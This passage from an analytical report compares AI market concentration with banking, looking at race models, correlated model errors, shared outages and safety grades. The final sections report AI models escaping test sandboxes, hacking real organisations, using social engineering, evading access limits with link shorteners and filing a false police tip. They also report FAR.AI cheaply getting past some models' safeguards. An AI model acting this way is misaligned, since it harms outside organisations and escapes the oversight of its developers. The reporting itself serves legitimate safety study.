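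Competition also reduces the profits that pay for safety. Suppose all the firms have the same costs and their products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Tsoy's formula then implies that, before investing in safety, each firm in a market of ten earns about 15% as much as each firm in a market of two. All ten together earn about a quarter less than the two. A firm in a crowded market may thus have a strong reason to invest in safety but little money to do it with, although the model leaves out catastrophes.

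### How people play the race

All these models assume that firms calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people actually do. Their analysis covers 338 people recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa. Each played a company competing with one other person to develop a technology.

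In each round, both players chose at the same time between "Safe", which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe", which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned more points. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if tied. But anyone who won or tied could have a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

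In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players would get 59 points each if both always chose Safe, but only about 7 each on average if both always chose Unsafe. Yet a player whose rival always chose Unsafe would do slightly better by matching the rival, because always choosing Safe would earn only about 5. Both players can therefore end up choosing Unsafe even though they would score more if both chose Safe.

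People often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, people were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and those who liked risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The clearest other pattern was that people copied their rivals. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

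The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those in the lead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

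The experiment can't show what happens when more competitors join, because each player had exactly one competitor. It also left out shared danger, since a setback hurt only the player who had it. Its most useful result for AI policy is probably that players copied each other. If developers do the same, one careless developer could make the others less careful, and a larger market is more likely to include a careless developer.

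*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models in races of two to five players. In the larger groups, Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. A model could also remember the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected points. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave, but they don't support the idea that each extra competitor has a predictable effect.

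### From five rivals to hundreds

Results for two to five rivals may be a poor guide to a market of hundreds. In Armstrong and colleagues' mild race, where each team knows only its own ability, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, but the same formula gives about 90% with a hundred. Several of the hundred will be almost equally able, so even a very strong team has to give up safety to win.

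Gan's calculations stop at five developers, but extending his formulas to a hundred gives very different results for his two versions. If the total danger at a given speed is fixed, a hundred developers are no more dangerous than four, since four already race as fast as they can. If each developer adds its own danger, the hurdle for a month's delay falls to about 1.4%, so each of the hundred would be much more careful than a developer in a market of three. But a catastrophe would still be almost certain (over 98%), because there would be a hundred dangerous projects instead of three.

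Neither version resembles a real market of hundreds of developers, because Gan's model gives every developer the same computing power and chance of winning. A company that fine-tunes a model to read X-rays isn't competing to build AGI, so it gives OpenAI no reason to hurry. Only developers close enough to the frontier to win the prize count as competitors in models like Gan's. One new company with enough chips would add to their number, even though four hundred more fine-tuning firms might not.

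Small firms could still affect the race indirectly. They increase the reward for being first if they buy from whichever frontier developer has the newest model, but reduce it if they can easily switch to a better model that arrives later.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a market of countless small firms, although they use AI agents rather than develop them. The agents can divert computing power from their owners' work to unauthorised tasks, and the total amount they divert affects the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each firm is too small to change that chance noticeably, so it ignores its own effect. In an economy with one industry, people can be better off if all the firms cut their AI capacity slightly.

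The first few competitors may cause most of this neglect of shared danger. In the main version of Gan's model, each developer counts only its own share of the danger, so going from one developer to three removes two-thirds of the incentive to be careful. Adding 297 more can remove at most the remaining third.

Pinter finds that having a single AI controller direct the agents of many small firms can either reduce or increase the computing power they divert. The controller takes more account of the common loss, which gives it a reason to divert less. But it also takes into account that diverting computing power lowers the wages its firms pay, which gives it a reason to divert more.

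## Whether a few large firms make a steadier system

Even if every developer took the same care, a market would be fragile if its members tended to fail together. Banking offers the most evidence on this, because economists can compare countries where three banks hold nearly all the assets with countries that have thousands of banks. Banks differ from AI developers in important ways, since a bank can collapse in days when its depositors panic and can drag down other banks that have lent to it. But people have debated for decades whether a few large banks are safer than many small ones, and they have had many real crises to study.

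### How competition changes a bank's risks

If a bank fails, its owners lose the profits they expected it to make. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's charter value. *Bank Competition and Stability*, a World Bank article by the economist Thorsten Beck, cites a 1990 paper by Keeley for the theory that competition reduces banks' profits and so leads them to take more risks.

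Suppose a bank can take a gamble with an 80% chance of earning $30 million and a 20% chance of ruining it. If the bank has few rivals and its future profits are worth $200 million, the gamble costs the owners $16 million on average (80% of $30 million minus 20% of $200 million). If competition has cut the value of those profits to $50 million, the same gamble earns them $14 million on average.

Competition has the opposite effect on bank borrowers. Boyd and De Nicoló argued in 2005 that a bank with little competition charges higher interest, which pushes its borrowers towards riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows $100,000 and doesn't have to repay it if its project fails. A safe project would return $115,000, and a risky one would return $122,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest, the business keeps $10,000 from the safe project and an average of $8,500 from the risky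 one, so it chooses the safe one. At 10%, it keeps $5,000 from the safe project and an average of $6,000 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one, and the bank now has a 50% chance of not being repaid.

Competition leads banks to take more risk and their borrowers to take less. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2026) points out that competition increases the share of bad loans only if its effect on the banks outweighs its effect on the borrowers.

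Large banks also have a reason to gamble that small ones lack. A government may consider a bank "too big to fail" and so be willing to rescue it to protect the economy. If the owners of the $200 million bank expected a rescue to let them keep it half the time, the gamble would gain them $4 million on average instead of costing them $16 million. Real rescues protect a bank's creditors more reliably than its owners, but that also encourages gambling, because creditors who expect to get their money back will lend cheaply to a risky bank. Governments sometimes protect customers of banks much smaller than the largest ones, as American regulators did for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023.

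An AI developer whose models run hospital or military systems might expect similar help, or at least light punishment. The investors and cloud companies that finance it would then have less reason to worry about the risks it takes. This weakens the argument that large developers are careful because they have more to lose.

*Bank Concentration and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2003) describes further arguments on both sides. Large banks can spread their loans over more places and industries, and the United States, with its many small banks, has had a much less stable history than Britain or Canada. But spreading loans doesn't help if a bank uses the extra safety to take on more debt. The paper cites Boyd and Runkle's study of 122 American banking groups, in which the larger groups had steadier returns on their assets but were no less likely to fail. The larger groups had borrowed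 more and earned less on their assets.

### Banking crises in 70 countries

To test these theories, Beck and colleagues compared 70 countries between 1980 and 1997, a period with 47 banking crises. They counted a crisis if the government nationalised banks on a large scale or took emergency measures such as freezing deposits, if at least 10% of banks' assets had gone bad, or if a rescue cost at least 2% of national income. They measured concentration by the three largest banks' share of all bank assets. That share averaged 72% and ranged from under 20% in the United States to 100% in many African countries.

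A simple comparison showed no clear link between concentration and crises. But after the researchers controlled for economic growth, inflation, deposit insurance and other conditions, crises were rarer in concentrated systems. The average country had about a 4% chance of a crisis beginning in any year. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration, a typical difference between countries, reduced this by about 1 percentage point. Over eighteen years, that would lower the chance of at least one crisis from roughly 52% to 42%.

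Crises were also rarer in countries that rejected a smaller share of applications for new banks and in those that restricted banks' activities less.

These results are compatible because concentration and freedom of entry are different things. One country might have three efficient banks with 80% of the business and let any qualified newcomer compete with them. Another might have fifty sheltered regional banks and turn every newcomer away. The first country would have both features that went with fewer crises, and the second would have neither.

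The results also suggest that protected profits are not the reason concentrated systems are safer. Barriers to entry protect banks' profits, so if those profits made banks cautious, countries that kept new banks out should have had fewer crises, but they had more. Beck and colleagues concluded that concentration probably helps in some other way, perhaps because large banks are better diversified or because a few banks are easier to supervise.

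They couldn't confirm either explanation. Rough measures of diversification, such as the size of banks and of the economy, didn't account for the effect of concentration, and neither did rough measures of how hard banks were to supervise, such as the number of banks. Two years later, *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, 2005) reported "suggestive evidence" for the diversification explanation.

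The evidence on entry is weaker than the evidence on concentration. NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises* (2004), a summary of the original study, notes that the researchers had no data on how regulations changed over time, so they had to apply surveys from the late 1990s to the whole study period. Countries that let new banks open also tended to have reliable courts and little corruption, and the effect of entry rules became much less clear when the researchers controlled for the quality of institutions.

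The concentration measure has a similar problem, because it is an average for 1988 to 1997 and many of the crises came earlier. The result still held when the researchers used only the 20 crises that came after their first measurement of concentration. The benefit was hard to detect in countries where three banks held more than about 87% of assets, though few such countries in the study had crises. The researchers also counted crises without measuring their severity, so concentrated systems could have had fewer but larger crises.

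Beck and colleagues found no sign that official capital requirements, reserve requirements or other safety regulations made crises less likely, so their research gives little support to the view that common rules matter more than the number of firms. But a survey of official rules may be a poor measure of how well each country enforced them.

### Risky banks in a steadier system

Later research revived the theory that profits make banks cautious. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) looked at changes in competition that came from outside each bank, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect, and found that more competition substantially increased a bank's risk. Competition reduced profits and charter values and led banks to offer riskier services outside their traditional business. Levine also co-wrote the 70-country study, which had suggested the opposite.

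Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does competition affect bank systemic risk?*, looked instead at whether banks' risks moved together. They found that competition encouraged banks to take different risks from one another, which made the banking system less fragile. According to a World Bank article on this research, regulatory costs that keep new banks out can increase fragility.

| Study | What the researchers compared | How they measured risk | Effect of more competition |
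|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Freedom to open banks in 70 countries | Whether a national crisis began | Less risk |
| Anginer and colleagues | Competition between banks | Whether banks' risks moved together | Less risk |
| Jiang and colleagues | Competition facing each bank | Risk of each bank | More risk |
| World Bank | Banks' power over prices in 79 countries | Each bank's cushion against losses | More risk on average |

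The studies of individual banks suggest that competition increases risk, while the studies of whole banking systems suggest that it reduces risk. Both could be right. Suppose ten competing banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least five fail in the same year is about 0.006%. If ten banks sheltered from competition each have only a 2% chance of failing but always fail together, the chance that at least five fail is 2%. Each competing bank is more likely to fail, but the competitive system is about 300 times less likely to lose at least half its banks in the same year.

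How much harm competition does also depends on the country. In the World Bank article, Beck describes work with two other economists on 79 countries between 1994 and 2009. A typical loss of market power reduced a bank's cushion against losses by 20% on average, but by 38% in a simulated country with more generous deposit insurance, tighter limits on banks' activities and banks with more similar sources of income.

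Competition was also more dangerous when banks were already in trouble, because they were more likely to take risks in the hope of recovering. An AI developer that is running out of money might take a similar risk by releasing a model before testing is finished. If competition is riskiest between similar firms, AI is worrying because the leading models are similar enough that users often have no strong preference between them.

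PolyU's *Does more banking competition actually make our financial system safer* (2026), which summarizes work by Jiang and colleagues, recommends that regulators who open a market to more banks also require larger capital buffers and more transparency, and strengthen oversight. This seems sensible, but larger buffers may not be enough. In the 79-country study, stricter capital requirements didn't reduce the harm from competition and may even have increased it.

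### How diversified banks can fail together

Spreading loans more widely can make each bank safer but also make it more likely that all banks fail at once. Suppose two regions have separate economies. In any year, each region has a 90% chance of no losses, an 8% chance that lenders lose 10% of what they have lent there, and a 2% chance that they lose 30%. Two equal-sized banks can each survive losses of up to 16% of their loans.

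If each bank lends only in its own region, it fails when that region loses 30%. If both banks divide their loans equally between the regions, a 30% loss in one region costs each bank only 15%, and both survive. But if the other region loses 10% in the same year, each bank loses 20% and both fail.

| Chance in a year | Each bank lends in its own region | Both banks lend in both regions |
|---|---|---|
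| A particular bank fails | 2% | 0.36% |
| At least one bank fails | 3.96% | 0.36% |
| Both banks fail | 0.04% | 0.36% |

Diversifying makes each bank less than a fifth as likely to fail, but makes both banks nine times as likely to fail together. A regulator who examined the banks one at a time would see only the improvement. Diversifying is still worthwhile here unless losing both banks at once is much worse than losing them in different years. For banks it often is much worse, because a failed bank's customers need another bank.

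Diversification is probably the best explanation for the stability of concentrated banking systems, but it doesn't apply very well to AI. A large bank has thousands of loans that mostly go bad for different reasons, while a large AI developer's products may all run on one model. Easier supervision is another explanation, and it applies better to AI because an auditor can examine five developers more thoroughly than five hundred on the same budget.

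### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Different developers' AI models can be alike even if they share no components, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

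Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more of the same mistakes. But so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. The overlap still matters if people rely on different models to make independent decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of this agreement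 is legitimate, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere, but a good applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to turn to.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, while independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

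Kohli converted this overlap into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always go wrong together. For the nine models r was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent models. On other tasks the result was between 2.0 and 2.5. Human annotators scored between about 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

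The table uses Kohli's formula to estimate how many independent developers each market would be equivalent to. The 0.9 in the last column is an illustrative figure for developers that all adapt the same model.

| Developers | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Separate models, as in Kohli's test (r = 0.391) | Adaptations of one model (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
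| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

At this level of correlation, a hundred developers with separate models would be equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, compared with 1.7 for three developers. Adding more developers could never raise that figure above about 2.6. A hundred developers that adapt the same model would be equivalent to fewer independent developers than three that each train their own.

This weakens the argument that many developers would catch one another's mistakes. If ten independent teams each have a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will spot it 97% of the time. But if the teams rely on AI models to look for flaws and together are only as effective as 2.2 independent teams, the chance falls to roughly 55%.

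### Problems with measuring overlap

Some measures make AI models look more alike than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two people who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

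The format of a test can also make models' errors overlap. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model. After Ali corrected for this, the remaining pattern was barely detectable.

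But an average correlation can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models. On open-ended mathematics and programming questions, all 67 failed together between 2.5 and 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. They almost never all failed together on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because at least one model was likely to guess correctly.

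Wrong answers on tests are only a rough guide to accidents, because two developers whose models misread the same sentence might still have different safeguards, release policies and security. The exact numbers in the table are therefore much less reliable than the general conclusion that adding similar developers soon stops adding independence.

### Many developers, few base models

Most small developers start from somebody else's model, so their models are less independent than those in Kohli's test. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked new adaptations of open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The share based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then, the share based on Meta's Llama had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44%.

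The shares of Qwen and Llama alone give an HHI of at least 4,880, about the same as a market with two equal-sized suppliers. Akimitsu's index for AI models was only about 490 because it counted how many models each developer had released. The same market can look much more concentrated when measured by where its models came from.

Model use in scientific research shows a similar but weaker pattern. Qwen made up about half of the open-weight choices in papers that used only one family of models, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

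The number of models also overstates how many developers are doing original work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants, 18 of them direct. Of those 18, 5 were fine-tuned versions and 13 were compressed copies, which need less memory but have no new training.

Lambert and Brand's figures cover only public adaptations with more than five downloads, so they miss firms that adapt models privately. Qwen is a large family of models (the Qwen3 series alone has 66 versions), and a flaw in one version may be absent from another. But the versions all come from one company, so a mistake in its training data or methods could affect many of them.

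Adding base models increases independence more than adding firms that adapt them. Suppose firms that share a base model have a correlation of 0.9 and all other pairs have Kohli's 0.391. A hundred firms that use one base model are then equivalent to 1.1 independent developers. This rises to about 1.8 with 99 firms spread equally over three base models, and to about 2.3 with 100 spread equally over ten. Going from a hundred firms to a thousand adds almost nothing if they all use the same base model.

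Firms that share a model can still fail separately if the failure comes from how they use it. One firm might connect the model to a hospital's prescription system without a human check, while another uses it to sort invoices.

### The outages of September 3, 2026

Otherwise unconnected developers can share computers. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on September 3, 2026. Some of Grok's services had problems for about three and a half hours. Its developer, SpaceXAI, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended at 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI reported a routing error from about 7:43 to 8:17 and a later period of errors.

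These three services received about 70% of web visits to seven leading chatbots the following month, according to Momentic. Only some of their users lost access, so the share of the market down at once was far less than 70%. But someone who paid for two of the three to have a backup might have found both unavailable.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, but is also its customer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a Memphis data centre that SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses, with computing power equivalent to about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. This makes a shared cause plausible for the Claude and Grok outages, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that any of the three outages were connected.

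ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that users on X suggested people who lost Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention this. It could still happen in a future outage, and a competitor is only useful as a backup if it has enough spare computers to serve everyone who switches at once. Anthropic also gets infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which should make it less likely that one failure takes down all its services, but means it shares suppliers with more of its competitors.

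Another outage had a clearer common cause. VentureBeat's *Cloud collapse* describes how a failure in the part of Google's cloud that checks users' identities disrupted the AI companies Replit, LlamaIndex and Character AI at the same time, and reportedly Spotify and Discord too. These companies looked separate to customers, but they all relied on Google's cloud. Having twice as many AI start-ups wouldn't have helped if the new ones had also relied on it.

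Most outages are narrower than this. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of figures from the internet monitoring company Ookla, lists 51 days of significant disruption to AI services in early 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of them, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Rapid growth seems to have caused many of Claude's problems, so a large developer can also have frequent small failures. A significant part of the downtime came from cloud infrastructure rather than the AI models.

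### Frequent small failures or rare large ones

Many small failures usually do less harm than one large failure if customers can switch to another provider, because the harm grows faster than the share of the market that fails. Losing a thirtieth of the market for a day is an inconvenience, but losing all of it could stop hospitals and banks from working properly.

Suppose an outage of the whole market would cost $10 billion, and the cost grows with the square of the share that fails. Losing a third of the market would cost about $1.1 billion, and losing a thirtieth about $11 million. The table shows the average annual cost if each developer has an equal market share and a 2% chance of failing each year.

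| Correlation between developers' failures | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $69 million | $11 million |
| 0.391, as in Kohli's test | $120 million | $85 million |
| Complete | $200 million | $200 million |

If failures are independent, having thirty developers instead of three reduces the average cost by about 85%. With the correlation from Kohli's test, it reduces the cost by only about 30%. Three developers with independent failures would cost the public less than thirty with that correlation. A government that wants a resilient market should therefore worry more about shared suppliers and base models than about the number of developers. It could, for example, require hospitals to have a backup that runs on a different model in a different company's data centre.

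Small failures are also easier to learn from. If a flaw in a model first causes trouble at a firm with a thousand customers, other developers can look for it in their own models before it affects a billion people. This works only if the firm reports the problem, and small AI firms may not, since many small workplaces fail to report worker injuries.

The comparison changes when one failure at any developer is enough to cause a disaster, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. Switching to another developer doesn't help then, and splitting the market among smaller firms doesn't reduce the harm. For this kind of harm, the risk at each firm matters more than the stability of the system, so the studies of individual banks are the better guide. They mostly found that competition increased risk.

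Shared models could reduce the chance of such a disaster. If thirty developers build on one carefully tested model, there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. But if that model has a dangerous flaw, all thirty developers' systems have it too.

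## What is known about AI developers by size

There is little direct evidence on how careful AI developers are. It consists mainly of one panel's grades, a few tests of safeguards and a series of incidents that developers mostly reported themselves. Almost none of it covers firms that only fine-tune other companies' models, although such firms would make up most of a market of many small developers.

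### Grades for nine developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, standard tests and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

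The table gives each company's overall score and three of its six grades. The risk assessment grade covers testing for dangerous abilities, and the safety frameworks grade covers published plans for handling them. The current harms grade covers how the models perform on safety tests and what damage they have reportedly done.

| Developer | Based in | Founded | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
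|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2015 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK (US owner) | 2010 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 2019 | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 2009 | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | 2023 | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
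| Mistral | France | 2023 | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Four of the largest developers received the four highest scores, which fits the claim that size helps developers pay for safety work. Those four and xAI have published safety frameworks, while the other four companies have not.

Even the leading developers left large gaps in their testing. None ran trials to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

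Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Large developers apparently feel pressure to race too, as the economic models predict.

### Size, country, age and openness

SpaceXAI is the clearest example that a developer's size doesn't ensure safety. It has vast computing power, but its score was about a quarter of Anthropic's, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

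Alibaba and Z.ai are probably the best-matched pair. Both are Chinese and known mainly for open-weight models, but Alibaba is a far larger company. Their scores are almost identical, and only Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba's size doesn't seem to have helped it, though one pair can't settle the question.

A company's age may matter more than its size. The three companies founded in 2023 were the only ones with failing scores, and they have had less time to write policies and hire safety staff. But Anthropic, the next youngest, scored highest.

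The index can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of country. All three Chinese companies are known mainly for open-weight models, as is Mistral, while the American companies keep their best models closed. The low Chinese scores may also reflect different disclosure habits, since Chinese developers rely more on national rules than on their own published policies. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers notes on Chinese law to reduce this bias.

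A company that takes precautions but doesn't publish them will get a low grade. The institute says it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor safety work, and it can't verify companies' claims. Grading companies on what they publish probably hurts small developers most, because writing a long policy document takes about as much work for a company with fifty employees as for one with five thousand.

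The grades for current harms depend less on paperwork, and they give a different ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and SpaceXAI. DeepSeek and Mistral still did badly, so the smaller developers are not all more careful than their paperwork suggests. These grades are also biased against the most popular products, because they count reported harms without adjusting for the number of users.

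Security is the hardest thing to compare. The institute couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. The argument that large developers are better at preventing theft therefore depends on what security costs, and there is little evidence of what each developer has done.

### Breaking the safeguards

Outsiders can test a model's resistance to misuse without relying on its developer's claims. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each model's safeguards reliably. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI got past those on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

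All four models come from very large developers, so the test doesn't compare large developers with small ones, but it does show how much large ones can differ. Google could easily afford stronger safeguards, and it had the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer's policies and wealth didn't reliably indicate whether its safeguards worked.

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up only of defences that at least one leading developer already uses. If every developer had to meet it, differences in size would matter less, although small developers might struggle to pay for some of the defences.

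Two comparisons from December 2026 include open-weight models. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that leading models differ greatly in how safely they behave as agents carrying out tasks on their own, and that open-weight models did worst. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, so that a model can't get the highest score by refusing everything.

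Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). This is a fair test of what a criminal could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. It is a less fair test of how careful the developer was, or of the risk when a hospital runs the same model with proper screening. A low score for an open-weight model may therefore reflect the model's openness more than its developer's size.

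Government testing could fill some of these gaps, but the results are hard for outsiders to use. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what the model could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government hadn't released details of its voluntary review process by August.

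### Incidents at the largest developers

In July 2026 OpenAI said its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised parts of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, according to Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. As is normal in such tests, Claude was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

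Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, in which a model it was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). These cases suggest that developers' failures could also be correlated through shared testing companies. If hundreds of small developers hired the same few companies, one badly configured test could cause accidents at many of them.

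The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an Anthropic Claude agent that used social engineering, the manipulation of people to get around security, during testing that the British government's AI Security Institute had permitted.

OpenAI had another problem in September. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models will no longer have internet access during training. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, because the Hugging Face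 incident showed that sandboxes alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the practical impact was minimal.

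One of these forms went to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model filled in the form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

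These incidents weaken the claim that wealth and experience prevent accidents, because the developers with the highest safety grades made basic mistakes, such as connecting a hacking test to the internet. But a large developer can stop work after an incident, as OpenAI did on its most capable models for eleven days. A start-up about to run out of money might not be willing to do that.

### Why a clean record proves little

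A small developer that has reported no such incidents might be careful, or it might just have run fewer tests. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test runs, or roughly one per 47,000 runs. A small developer that carried out 5,000 similar runs a year, with the same risk per run, would have about a 90% chance of having no break-ins that year. Even if the risk per run were ten times as high, it would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

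A small developer may also fail to notice an incident. Anthropic's first search missed some runs that had internet access. The fourth break-in happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious as the first four. A company with forty employees might not keep such detailed records or search them.

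A developer that finds an incident may prefer not to disclose it, because disclosure can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Many small developers also have no legal duty to report. Small workplaces seem to leave many injuries unreported, and AI incidents may be even easier to hide because the victim may never learn that a model caused the harm.

Disclosure can make careful developers look dangerous. A safety ranking based on the number of incidents each AI company disclosed in 2026 would put Anthropic near the bottom, although it came first in the Future of Life Institute's index. Public criticism of a company that reports its mistakes may also discourage other companies from looking for their own.

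The reviewers faced the same problem when they graded how companies treat whistleblowers. Nobody had reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers noted this, while others said there was little to evaluate.

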